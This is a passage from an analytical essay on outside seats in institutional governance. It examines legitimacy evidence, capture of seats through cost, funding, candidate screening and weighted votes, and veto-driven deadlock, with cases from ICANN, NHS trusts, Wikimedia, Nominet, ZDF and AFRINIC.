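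These figures suggest that procedure and results matter more to participants than an equal share of influence, but they do not show cause and effect, because a person who already trusts ICANN may judge its accountability generously. Participants also rated the chance for all stakeholders to take part at 3.67 out of 4 in importance, only slightly below transparency (3.86) and expertise (3.81). *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, which draws on the same interviews, concludes that ICANN's own features explain only part of people's confidence in it.

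#### The people the surveys missed

Neither survey covered the general public, because too few people know about ICANN to have a view. The 305 community participants cannot represent the public. They had to have attended at least three of nine ICANN meetings, which excludes anyone who could not afford to go or who left after one bad experience. Of the 467 insiders, 120 were white men over 40 with advanced English from richer countries, and only five were younger women of color without advanced English from poorer countries. Individual users have a constituency, but its participants are self-selected and, as Jongen and Scholte point out, have little systematic communication with the wider public.

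Nobody asked the same questions before 2016, so the scores cannot show whether the Empowered Community raised confidence. The interviews also ended four months before the dispute over the sale of .org began, so they do not capture any effect it had on confidence.

### Experiments on who decides

Experiments can separate the effect of participation from everything else people know about an organization. Researchers describe the same decision to randomly assigned groups, tell each group that different people took part in making it, and compare the reactions.

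Adding civil society groups seems to increase legitimacy. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) ran three survey experiments on global climate policy. Public support rose when negotiators added civil society groups and fell when they excluded them. People reacted more to a change than to an arrangement that stayed the same. Gampfer inferred that governments could win support for ambitious climate policies by involving civil society more. But people may like a broader negotiation and still reject a resulting policy, such as a fuel tax.

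Another pair of experiments tested whether Americans objected to private bodies making decisions without governments. Neuner (2020), in *Public Opinion and the Legitimacy of Global Private Environmental Governance*, surveyed 503 people online in 2016 and a more balanced sample of 1,012 in 2018. The comparison group read a short description of the Forest Stewardship Council and the International Organization for Standardization, which writes standards for companies. About 60% of this group favored such bodies setting environmental standards. Other groups also read that these bodies work largely without formal government participation, and some of these groups read that politicians or journalists had criticized the bodies as undemocratic.

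| Added information | Change in support, 2016 (0–1 scale) | Change in support, 2018 (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments have no formal part | −0.039 (not significant) | −0.020 (not significant) |
| Criticism from politicians and activists | −0.081 | – |
| Criticism from journalists | – | −0.060 |
| Criticism from Democratic politicians | – | −0.056 |
| Criticism from Republican politicians | – | −0.010 (not significant) |

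Neuner concludes that the public turns against these bodies because well-known people criticize them, not because of how they make decisions. The results point in that direction, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. In the 2018 sample, the true effect of learning that governments had no formal part could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.02, so it might be as large as the effect of criticism.

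*Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports a larger experiment, with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's beliefs about international organizations more than the organizations' own messages did. An organization that gives civil society groups a seat may therefore benefit mostly from what those groups say about it afterwards, but they may also use their inside knowledge to criticize it.

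### Whether a seat adds anything to a fair process or a good result

People who take part in a decision are more likely to get what they want, and they may think the process was fair for that reason alone. Researchers in Sweden ran 28 experiments to separate the effect of taking part from the effect of getting the preferred result. In some, they gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. They varied how the class decided, for example by a direct vote or through representatives. In other experiments, people read about a local decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, made by experts, elected politicians or a referendum. Participants said beforehand which result they preferred, and afterwards rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

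Getting the result they preferred affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as how the decision was made. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got their way also thought the process fairer than people who did not. Letting people vote directly increased acceptance, but it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided. In one experiment, giving the representatives elected by participants a majority rather than a minority on the deciding body made no reliable difference to how fair the process seemed.

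Most participants in the main experiments were high school students, but a final test on 1,001 Swedish adults gave similar results. It concerned local bans on begging, a live political issue at the time. People accepted the decision much more readily when they got the result they preferred. Whether a referendum or the council decided had only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. Two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that getting the preferred result made people much more willing to accept a decision.

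Other research finds a larger role for procedure. In a field experiment, people saw a decision as more legitimate when it followed a vote or a discussion than when it followed neither, but adding discussion to a vote did not increase legitimacy further. Voting and discussion had this effect because they made people feel they had influenced the decision. A survey experiment in four countries found that both the procedures and the performance of international organizations affected whether people thought them legitimate. Fair procedures may therefore build trust in an institution over many years even if they do little to help people accept a decision they dislike.

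The delegate who holds an outside seat votes and experiences real influence, but the millions of people the delegate represents do not. On this evidence, a seat would do little by itself to make those people accept a decision that hurts them. It could still help indirectly, by changing the decision or making the process visibly fairer.

The findings of the Swedish experiments may not apply to company boards. The experiments compared procedures that people in a stable democracy already regarded as normal, and a town council has an elected mandate whichever party controls it. A company board has no public mandate, so adding outsiders to it might make more difference, but none of these experiments tested that.

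### Elected governors in English hospitals

England has given the public formal authority over hospital boards for more than twenty years. Since 2004, parts of the National Health Service (NHS) have been able to become foundation trusts, which have more independence from ministers. Local people can join a trust as members for free. Public and patient members elect more than half of the trust's council of governors, staff elect some of the others, and local organizations appoint the rest. The governors oversee the board of directors, which runs the hospital.

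During a parliamentary debate on abolishing the councils, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026) reproduces, the Conservative health spokesperson Caroline Johnson went through their main powers:

- Governors appoint and can remove the board's chair and its non-executive directors, the outside members who supervise the managers. They also set these directors' pay. Removal needs the support of three-quarters of the council.
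- The trust needs the approval of more than half of the governors to change its constitution or make a transaction that the constitution defines as significant.
- Governors must approve a merger, an acquisition, a division of the trust or its dissolution.
- They must also approve large increases in income from outside the NHS.

These powers are stronger than those individual internet users have at ICANN. A council of governors can dismiss the chair or stop a merger without support from any other body.

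The elections attracted less interest than the councils' powers might suggest. Johnson, who opposed abolishing the councils, conceded that some of them had not drawn "huge interest". Turnout figures can also overstate public participation, because only members can vote and members sign themselves up. If a trust serves 500,000 people and 2,000 of its 10,000 public members vote, turnout is 20%, but the voters are only 0.4% of the people the trust serves. ICANN's public election in 2000 had the same weakness.

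There is also little evidence that governors changed what hospitals did. In the same debate, the Labour MP Peter Prinsley said governors had told him they were sometimes disappointed by how little influence they had, and he asked for examples of governors who had influenced their trusts. Gregory Stafford, a Conservative who wanted to keep the councils and give governors more power, offered none in reply. He agreed that in many cases, if not most, governors could not change things as they would like.

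This evidence is testimony from politicians rather than a systematic count, and directors may also have avoided decisions they expected governors to block. Still, it is striking that people who could legally dismiss a hospital's chair said they had little influence. One likely reason is that governors are unpaid volunteers who depend on the board for much of their information, and dismissing a chair is too drastic a response to most disagreements.

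#### The decision to abolish the councils

In July 2025 the government announced in its 10 Year Health Plan that foundation trusts would no longer have to have governors. The government's *Health Bill providers fact sheet* calls the councils a "one-size-fits-all" model and says trusts should choose ways of involving the public that suit their communities. Karin Smyth, the health minister, told the committee in June 2026 that governors had given helpful advice in some trusts, but that some of their work duplicated that of national regulators. She said trusts could keep parts of their existing arrangements, but the governors' legal powers would end.

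Most of those powers would go to the Secretary of State for Health, the minister in charge of the NHS. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026), the minister, rather than local governors, would appoint trust boards. The Liberal Democrat MP Helen Morgan said this would mean appointing 143 chairs and roughly 1,000 non-executive directors, and warned that a future minister could choose people for their politics. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, argues in its *Parliamentary briefing* that the change compromises the independence the government says it wants to restore.

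The abolition was not yet law in autumn 2026. The government still described the changes as proposals when it updated its fact sheet on 9 September. It planned to have the bill passed by 1 April 2027, according to NHS Providers' *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors*.

The governors' record suggests that elected seats do not create legitimacy by themselves. The councils had real powers and a public electorate, yet even some of their defenders in Parliament described them as weak. It is harder to say whether governors made hospitals more legitimate in patients' eyes. Comparing foundation trusts with other NHS trusts would not settle this, because hospitals generally had to perform well to become foundation trusts, and patients might trust them more for their performance.

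The governors also could not protect their own position. They could veto a change to their trust's constitution, but their authority came from an Act of Parliament, which Parliament can repeal without their consent. At ICANN, by contrast, the board cannot remove the Empowered Community's main powers unless the Community agrees.

### The objection that nobody authorized the delegates

Even if outside seats made people more confident in an organization, the people in those seats might have no right to decide for others. One objection is that power over other people needs their authorization, normally through an election in which they have an equal vote, and that selected stakeholders do not have it. At ICANN, for example, a constituency of noncommercial users chooses a delegate who helps to select directors. A teacher in Nairobi whose school depends on its website may never have heard of this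 delegate, did not choose them and cannot remove them. Being well informed and well meaning would not give the delegate the teacher's authorization, since a company director may be both as well.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) similarly argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that, without careful selection, citizens invited to deliberate on AI will often "lack mandates and competence" to make assumptions about people who are absent. Inviting a wider range of people helps only partly, because the people a general-purpose system affects keep changing as its uses change.

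If the objection holds, moving the power to appoint NHS directors from governors to the minister might make that power better authorized, even though local people would lose their say. The minister answers to a Parliament that every adult citizen can help elect, while a self-selected membership elects most governors. Defenders of the governors' councils can reply that a general election decides hundreds of issues at once, so residents cannot use it to dismiss the chair of their local hospital.

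The objection also applies to the boards that outsiders would restrain. Stockholders or sitting directors choose most company boards, and the public authorized neither. The objection therefore supports government regulation better than it supports leaving a company's board alone. But American regulation of a worldwide system has the same problem, because the teacher in Nairobi has no vote in American elections either.

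#### Being affected as a source of authority

One reply relies on the principle that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. If a delegate points out harm to users that the board missed, the decision may be better justified even though nobody elected the delegate.

This is a good reason to have users' interests represented, but it does not show that a particular delegate should represent them. The teacher's stake gives the teacher a claim to be heard, which the delegate cannot simply take over. A guardian may act for a young child without the child's permission, but adults can reasonably object to a guardian they did not choose. The reply is more convincing when the delegate consults the people affected, reports back to them and can lose the seat if they are dissatisfied. The reply also leaves open who counts as affected, which is the boundary problem again.

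#### The right to challenge decisions

Cohen and Suzor put more weight on contestability, the public's ability to challenge decisions and get a response. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that citizens should be able to use institutions such as courts and ombudsmen to contest decisions that ignore their interests. Voting alone cannot guarantee that everyone's interests are considered. For example, everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, but if a product exposes only a small minority to it, the majority may not see a problem.

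On this view, nobody has to claim to speak for the whole public. Decision-makers can be wrong about what the public wants, as long as outsiders can find the mistake and force them to deal with it. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for this: people must be able to organize, power must be divided so that the decision-maker does not also judge the complaint, and challengers must have information that the organization does not control. Forums run by a company often fall short because the company chooses the questions and decides which recommendations to accept.

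If legitimacy depends on people being able to contest decisions, an outside seat serves to help them do so. A seat can give a group early access to information, recognition as a constituency gives people a way to organize, and a veto or a right to go to arbitration divides power. A delegate who exposes a bad decision needs less of a mandate than one who claims to decide on the public's behalf, because others remain free to judge for themselves. This argument is weaker for a veto, because blocking a decision imposes the result on everyone, including people who supported the decision.

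The main difficulty is that challenges take time, money and expertise, so well-organized groups will make more of them. A trademark owner can pay lawyers to contest an ICANN policy, but a teacher in Nairobi probably cannot. Formal recognition does not remove this inequality. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee had a recognized role in 2026 and still could not get a public forum on the paused reviews. People with no constituency need another route, such as an independent ombudsman who can investigate individual complaints and require the board to answer them in public.

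## How outside seats are captured

A narrow interest group can capture an outside seat without breaking any rule. It can send people to every meeting until the other side gives up, or gain control over who may run for the seat. Most methods take time or money, so who captures a seat depends largely on who thinks it is worth it.

### Why one company turns up and its customers do not

A party has reason to take part in a decision when the gain it can expect from its influence is greater than the cost:

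Δp × G > C

G is what the party gains by winning, Δp is how much its participation raises the chance of winning, and C is the cost of time, travel and expertise.

Suppose a proposed rule would let one firm charge a million users $3 more each, for a gain of $3 million a year. If sending someone to every meeting costs the firm $30,000 a year and raises the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, attendance is worth 0.05 × $3 million = $150,000, five times its cost. A user who attended the same meetings to oppose the rule, with the same effect on the odds, could expect to save 15 cents.

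The users' combined loss would equal the firm's gain, and three cents from each user would pay for a delegate. But every user benefits from the delegate whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Collecting the money from a million people would also cost more than three cents each. Ten businesses with $300,000 each at stake could easily agree to split the cost.

A board seat gives users more influence than they would have by sending in comments, but somebody still has to pay for their delegate's time and for the research needed to argue with the firm's experts.

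The model leaves out people who take part from conviction, as many of ICANN's volunteers do. It also treats industry as a single party, although companies often want opposite things. But travel costs clearly affect who attends. ICANN reported that 44.6% of in-person attendees at its June 2026 meeting in Seville came from Europe and 16.1% from Asia and the Pacific. Lindqvist, ICANN's president, reported shares of 14.6% and 57.7% for the previous meeting, in India. These figures do not separate companies from civil society.

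### The price of a .org name

Until ICANN removed the price cap from the .org contract in 2019, the Public Interest Registry could raise its price by no more than 10% a year. There were close to 10.3 million .org names at the time, according to CircleID's *The .Org Price Caps Removed Under New Agreement With ICANN* (2019), and each cost just under $10 a year. A $5 increase would have brought the registry about $51 million more a year, while a charity with one name would have paid $5 more a year.

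The cap was fairly loose. Increases of 10% every year would have taken a $10 price to about $26 after ten years. But it protected nonprofits from a sudden jump. CircleID's *Non-Profit Organizations Oppose the Removal of .Org Price Cap* (2019) describes a joint letter in which the YMCA, National Public Radio, AARP and others defended the cap.

ICANN's comment periods rarely attract more than 50 submissions, according to The Register (2019), but ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) lists 3,326 messages on this contract. In an analysis published by CircleID (2020), the Internet Commerce Association, a trade body for domain investors, counted 98.1% of the comments as opposed. The association had a stake in the result, but The Register also found only six comments in favor, all from industry lobbyists.

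This is consistent with the model even though most of these people had only a few dollars at stake, because an email takes only minutes to write and the campaign had organizers with much more to lose. A $5 increase per name would have cost an investor with 10,000 names an extra $50,000 a year. Murphy (2019), in *org now has no price caps*, reported that the opposition began with domain investors whom the association had alerted and later spread to nonprofits and other owners.

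The comments had almost no effect, and ICANN signed the contract without the cap on 30 June. The board never formally voted on it. *ICANN explains how .org pricing decision was made* (Murphy, 2019) reports that staff consulted the directors twice, that the directors did not object, and that the chief executive was responsible for the decision. The association complained that staff had not given the board an accurate analysis of the comments. If that is right, the directors learned about the opposition mainly from a summary by staff who wanted to sign the contract.

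Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked ICANN to reconsider. The Foundation's main complaint was about another part of the contract. Murphy (2019) reported in *org price cap complaints more like “spam” says Ombudsman* that ICANN's Ombudsman sided with ICANN and called many of the comments "more akin to spam".

This doesn't prove that the registry had captured ICANN. ICANN also lifted the caps on .biz and .info, and the new .org contract required the registry to pay a $25,000 annual fee that other registries already paid, so staff may have wanted the same terms for everyone. The registry was a nonprofit and said it had no specific plans to raise prices, though less than five months later it agreed to a sale to a private equity firm. The registry's advantage over the owners of .org names is clearer. It negotiated the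 contract as a party to it, while they could only submit comments on a draft.

### Forty initiatives with civil society at the table

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) provides the broadest evidence on what happens when civil society gets seats. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, studied 40 multistakeholder initiatives that set international standards affecting human rights. They included the Forest Stewardship Council and the Fair Labor Association, which deals with working conditions in clothing factories and on farms. Over ten years, its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analyzed more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures, and observed meetings.

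Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% had both industry and civil society representatives, and 40% had government representatives. Only 13% had seats for the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or residents near a mine, and those people never held a majority. Civil society organizations were supposed to speak for them instead.

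MSI Integrity concluded that these organizations were badly placed to do so. They had less money and fewer staff than the companies, especially if they came from poorer countries. They disagreed among themselves and had to spend time agreeing on a position. They generally needed companies' votes to pass a major reform, and the procedures were slow and technical enough for opponents to wear them down by delay. In terms of the model, the seats gave civil society some influence, but that influence was hard to use.

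The review concluded that multistakeholder initiatives had failed as a way to protect human rights, though they could still build trust and help companies learn. Almost a third of the initiatives it examined had no complaints procedure. In the previous five years, only five of the twenty oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run four multistakeholder initiatives, disputed the verdict in Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that the initiatives differ too much for sweeping conclusions, that their founders meant them to supplement government regulation, and that abuses that never happened are very hard to count. He also conceded serious flaws, including the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board.

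Freeman was defending his own work, but MSI Integrity had a position to promote too, since it was about to start campaigning for businesses owned by workers and communities. Its review did not compare these industries with similar ones that had no initiative, so it cannot show whether abuses would have been worse without one. The figures on who holds seats are more reliable, but most of these initiatives differ from ICANN in that companies join voluntarily and can leave if they lose, whereas ICANN's board cannot leave the Empowered Community.

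### Paying for the seat

A civil society group needs money, and the most willing donor may be the industry it is supposed to watch. The .org dispute involved a similar financial tie. The Public Interest Registry passes money to the Internet Society, as Murphy noted, and some of the Internet Society's local chapters belong to ICANN's At-Large Community. A higher price for .org could therefore have benefited the parent organization of groups whose role at ICANN was to represent the people paying that price.

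Such funding creates a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. Volunteers in a local chapter may never see the money and may disagree with headquarters. But donors seldom need to give instructions, because a group that depends on a donor can guess which positions would put its next grant at risk. Outsiders then have no good way to tell whether the group holds a position sincerely or to protect its funding.

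### Deciding who may stand

Sitting board members can also protect themselves by choosing which critics join them. They have the most control when they appoint their own successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's outside trust do, but they can get nearly as much by screening candidates before an election.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, had a bitter dispute over this in 2025. Of its twelve trustees, the board appoints five, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales holds one seat, and volunteers and affiliated organizations select six. The vote for those six seats is officially only a recommendation. According to *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025), the bylaws required a community vote until 2020, when the trustees unanimously replaced it with a vaguer "nomination process".

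Seventeen people applied for two seats in 2025. Twelve met the eligibility rules, and the affiliates cut the list to six. The original timetable put background checks after the vote. On 21 August, two committees moved the checks and interviews earlier and postponed voting until 8 October. On 1 October the board adopted a new review policy, under which its lawyers consider, among other things, whether a candidate would create reputational risk. Two days later the chair announced a ballot of four candidates. The board had dropped the other two, Lane Rasberry and Ravan Al-Taie, and the chair did not mention them.

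Rasberry said the board had told him he lacked experience in community decision-making and could try again in two years. Another veteran editor replied that Rasberry had been editing for over 15 years and had made 60,000 edits. A newspaper article had attacked Al-Taie over her posts about the Israel–Hamas conflict, and she said its poor translation had distorted her words. More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia organizations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many signatories promised to boycott the vote. Participation was still roughly in line with earlier years. The Signpost (2025) reported that Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński won the seats.

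The board defended the removals on practical grounds. Trustees are responsible for the foundation and have to be able to work with whoever joins them, and the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) explained that checking candidates before the vote avoids a result the board cannot carry out. Rejecting a winner would probably have caused even more anger. Two of the three members of the committee that recommended the removals held community seats, and the full board was unanimous, so appointed trustees did not simply overrule elected ones.

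Still, the board changed the procedure partway through a contest and then used it to remove a third of the finalists. Trustees who once won a community vote can also find critics inconvenient. James Heilman, a former trustee, thought the board had removed one candidate partly for speaking up for transparency. Most of these details come from *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. The events involved a member of its team, who had no part in the article. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* gives the same numbers and original timetable.

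In July 2026 the board proposed much stricter rules for candidates, as described in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026). A candidate would need two years' experience, within the previous six, in a listed role, such as serving on an arbitration committee, chairing an affiliate that employs full-time staff, advising one of the board's committees, or governing another organization at least a tenth of the foundation's size. People with this experience would probably need less training. But ordinary editors without it could no longer stand, and people who have risen through an institution's committees may be less inclined to challenge it. The board invited comments on the draft.

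### Weighted votes and friendly members

If members elect the board, an interest can sign up new members who will vote its way, as national campaigns did in ICANN's 2000 election. It can also collect other members' votes by proxy, and a dispute over proxies derailed an election at AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry. If an organization weights votes by members' size, its largest members start with an advantage.

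Nominet, the nonprofit company that runs .uk, gives its members votes according to how many domains they manage. Most are registrars or domain dealers. No member may hold more than 3% of all votes. By 2021 many members thought Nominet had strayed too far from running .uk by expanding into security and radio spectrum, as Domain Name Wire's *Vote to shakeup Nominet passes* (2021) reported. Simon Blackler, who ran a hosting company, organized a petition to remove five of the eleven directors. The chief executive resigned the day before the meeting, and on 22 March the members voted on the other four. Civica Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2021) gives the result:

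| | For removal | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | 2,432,105 | 2,179,477 | 52.7% |
| Members voting | 740 | 632 | 53.9% |

Murphy (2021), in *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote*, thought a handful of large registrars had swung the vote, and named Tucows and Namecheap as the largest to support removal publicly. This is plausible because the winning margin was 252,628 votes. Members cast about 4.6 million votes, so the 3% cap was at least 138,000. If one registrar at the cap had changed sides, the gap would have moved by about 277,000 votes, which is more than the margin.

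The four directors would have lost even if each member had had one vote, which favors the other reading, that the members held an unresponsive board to account. Turnout was 53.5%, extraordinarily high for Nominet, and the directors admitted at the meeting that they had been slow to recognize how discontented the members were.

Both readings concern Nominet's members, but most people who own or use a .uk address are not members. Registrars may be good proxies for them on questions such as wholesale prices, which both would like to be lower, but registrars have their own interests to protect on others, such as a costly duty to check customers' identities. The members' power was also limited: they wanted to put two replacements on the board, but the directors refused to hold a vote, citing legal advice that the resolution was invalid (Wood, 2021, *Update from the Board on proposed resolution*).

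Australia's domain body, auDA, tried to balance sellers and buyers by giving each a separate class of members and requiring a majority in both. When members proposed removing the chair and two other independent directors, the buyers' class voted in favor but the sellers' class voted overwhelmingly against, so the proposals failed. According to auDA's *Statement on the Outcome of Today’s SGM Vote*, turnout was 64% among sellers and 29% among buyers. That gap is consistent with the cost model, but the sellers could have blocked the removals even if every buyer had voted. Separate majorities, like those in the Forest Stewardship Council's chambers, can therefore also let a group protect directors it likes.

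### Governments and the ZDF ruling

Governments can pressure outside representatives in ways that companies usually cannot. Freeman described periodic harassment of anti-corruption activists who worked in or alongside the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which governments and companies disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals. Other governments exert influence through their own seats.

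ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, has two supervisory councils. The Television Council sets program guidelines, approves the budget and elects the director general. The smaller Administrative Council oversees management. In 2009 the director general could not reappoint ZDF's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, because the Administrative Council would not agree (Doerr, *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences*). A state premier who sat on that council had tried to influence the decision directly. Two state governments then challenged the law governing who sat on the councils.

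The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) found the composition of both councils unconstitutional. The court grouped everyone who holds or competes for political power, including ministers, members of parliament, mayors and delegates of political parties. This group held 34 of the 77 seats on the Television Council (44%) and 6 of the 14 on the Administrative Council (43%). The court limited it to a third of each council, so that there would be at least two members from outside politics for every politician.

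Limiting politicians to a third of the seats also removes their veto over the choice of director general. Electing a director general took three-fifths of the Television Council, or 47 of 77 votes. The 43 members from outside politics could not reach that number alone, so the politicians could block any candidate by acting together. Under the limit, the other members have at least two-thirds of the seats, which is more than three-fifths.

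The Federal Constitutional Court expected politicians to look for ways around a simple cap, and it added several rules to stop them.

- The cap has to apply to the councils' committees too, because committees largely settle decisions before the full council meets.
- Ministers, members of parliament and leading party officials may not occupy the seats of civil society groups.
- State premiers may reject a group's nominee only in exceptional cases and for specific legal reasons. Previously they had picked 16 members of the Television Council themselves.
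- Nobody may dismiss a council member without an important reason. The states, the federal government, the parties and the churches had been able to recall their delegates at will.
- Lawmakers have to keep the list of groups with seats from "petrification", for example by reviewing it regularly, so that large, established associations do not hold them forever.
- The public must have easy access to agendas and to minutes or a substantial account of the results.

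Justice Andreas Paulus, who dissented in part, thought all this was too weak. He wanted to bar members of governments from the Administrative Council. In his account, all but one of the Television Council's members belonged to one of two political "circles of friends", which settled most questions before the official sessions. Representatives of social groups went along with this because their associations needed politicians' goodwill on other matters.

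The states agreed on a new treaty, and in January 2016 the Television Council shrank from 77 members to 60, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*. The formal cap has held. But Stawowy (2025), in *Im öffentlichen Auftrag*, checked the council members of twelve German public broadcasters in 2024 and also counted those who belonged to a party but had come from some other kind of organization:

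| Council | Politicians before the ruling | Politicians in 2024 | Politicians and other party members in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDF Television Council | 44% | 32% | 60% |
| ZDF Administrative Council | 43% | 33% | 83% |
| Average of twelve broadcasters, program councils | – | 24% | 41% |
| Average of twelve broadcasters, administrative councils | – | 15% | 53% |

Ten of the twelve people on ZDF's Administrative Council have a party connection, in a country where only a small minority of adults belong to a party. Ordinary party membership is legal under the ruling, and it does not prove that a trade unionist or charity director takes orders from a party. These members also belong to rival parties. Still, the ruling seems to have done much less to stop parties from influencing who fills the seats than it did to remove politicians from some of them.

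### Matching safeguards to the routes

No single rule deals with all these routes, and most safeguards leave a gap that a determined interest can use.

| Route | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Industry can afford to attend and users cannot | Pay and research staff for user delegates | Whoever provides the money can cut it |
| Companies fund civil society delegates | Conflict rules and disclosure of income | Indirect ties, such as money that passes through a parent organization |
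| Delegates grow close to the people they oversee | Term limits | New delegates know less than permanent staff |
| The board screens its own critics | An independent eligibility panel | Someone has to choose the panel |
| Members recruit allies or hold very large votes | Caps on votes, or a lottery | One owner can control several members |
| Governments fill seats with loyal people | A cap on state-linked seats and protection from dismissal | Party members in other groups' seats |

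Paid participation lowers the cost that outside groups bear in the model. If the organization covered the $30,000 for the users' delegate in the earlier example, the million users would no longer have to organize a collection. Among German broadcasters, Stawowy found that WDR, in western Germany, paid council members €1,000 a month while the broadcaster in Saarland paid no monthly allowance, and that the offices supporting the councils had between 2.5 and 12 staff positions. The support staff may matter more than the allowance, because a delegate without them depends on management for information. The charter can fix the budget in advance or tie it to revenue, so that the board can't cut it to punish a delegate who challenges it.

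Term limits have a less certain effect. They keep a delegate from getting too comfortable with management and give other people a turn. But a company can send the same lawyer for twenty years, even as directors change, so limits that apply only to delegates may widen the gap in expertise. Staggered terms help by keeping some experienced delegates in place. Term limits don't address the German court's concern about which groups hold seats, because an association can replace its delegate every few years and keep the seat for decades.

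Protecting delegates from dismissal also makes it harder for users to replace one who is lazy or compromised. ZDF's council members need this protection because a state premier could otherwise recall anyone who voted against the premier's wishes. At ICANN, however, nominating bodies hold directors to account through the threat of removal without cause. One compromise would let the group that chose a delegate dismiss them, but only by a public vote with published reasons.

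A lottery is the best defense against stacked membership. A hundred recruits could have chosen the African winner of ICANN's 2000 election. If organizers drew a panel of 100 at random from a pool of 100,000, a hundred recruits in that pool would get an average of one place every ten draws. At Wikimedia, Heilman wanted elected community members, bound by confidentiality, to oversee who may stand. Drawing those overseers by lot from experienced editors would make it harder for the board or its critics to fill the panel with allies. A lottery doesn't protect members after they are selected, when lobbyists can approach them and the organization's staff decide what they read.

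## How shared authority stalls, and how rules keep decisions moving

Many safeguards against capture, such as auDA's separate majorities for buyers and sellers, give more groups the power to block a decision. Each added veto makes it harder for one interest to take control, but also for the organization to decide anything.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose n parties must all agree to a decision, and each independently agrees with probability p. The chance that they all agree is pⁿ. For five parties that each agree 90% of the time, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

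| Parties that must agree | Each agrees 80% of the time | Each agrees 90% of the time | Each agrees 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |

If each party has a 90% chance of agreeing, requiring agreement from four of the five parties instead of all five raises the chance of success from 59% to 92%. Requiring only three raises it above 99%.

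Real parties read the same staff papers and often object to the same things, so their decisions are not independent. If all five parties object to the same tenth of the proposals, they all agree on the other 90%. If each party objects to a separate tenth, with no overlap, only 50% pass. So when each party agrees 90% of the time, the chance of unanimity can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The formula also treats each proposal as fixed, but parties can bargain. Suppose a change would earn four groups $5 million each and cost the fifth $2 million. The fifth would veto it, but if the others paid the fifth $3 million, all five would gain. Groups that cannot pay each other can trade concessions instead. But bargaining can fail. The fifth group knows the change is worth $20 million to the others and may demand $15 million. If it overestimates how much they will pay, the change fails, even though all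 five could have gained from it.

Rules that make decisions easy also make it easier for some groups to impose losses on others. Suppose a new fee would earn four groups $1 million each and cost the fifth $5 million. It would pass by four votes to one, even though it would leave the five groups $1 million worse off in total. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that when a rule requires more people to agree, each person faces less risk that others will impose a loss on them, but reaching a decision takes more time and effort. The best rule minimizes the sum of these expected losses and the time and effort of deciding. It will require more agreement for decisions that could ruin someone than for routine ones.

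One objection is that a veto protects whoever benefits from the current rules, who may not be a vulnerable minority. If the rules harm a group, any other party can veto the change that group needs.

### Deadlock, lost quorum and litigation

Shared authority can stall in several ways that need different remedies. In a deadlock between blocs, everyone attends and votes, but neither side has enough votes to win. A tie-breaking vote can settle this.

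A tie-breaker cannot help a body that has lost its quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If too many seats are empty, the remaining members cannot make decisions even if they all agree. Somebody has to fill the seats or lower the minimum.

Litigation can also stop a body from acting even when it has enough members and a clear majority. A court may order it not to carry out a decision, or may block the money it needs to operate. Africa's internet address registry lost its quorum while litigation was also keeping it from acting, and each problem made the other harder to solve.

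### AFRINIC, the registry that lost its board

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) distributes internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region and records who holds them. Its resource members, the more than 2,000 organizations with addresses from AFRINIC, elect its eight directors. Six represent parts of the region, and two can come from anywhere in it. AFRINIC is legally a Mauritian company without international immunity, so a court in Mauritius can halt its elections or freeze its bank accounts.

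The dispute concerns IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer kind, which sell for more than the registry charges its members. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* reports that, starting in 2013, AFRINIC gave 6,291,456 of them to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by Lu Heng. Measurements in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* link the company to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses found in use outside Africa.

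In July 2021 AFRINIC tried to end Cloud Innovation's membership and take back its IP addresses, alleging that the company had broken its service agreement. Cloud Innovation went to court, won an order blocking this, and had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen. The Geneva Graduate Institute student project *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026) cites a ruling that lists at least nine applications for injunctions by Cloud Innovation. The court considered whether these applications were an abuse of process.

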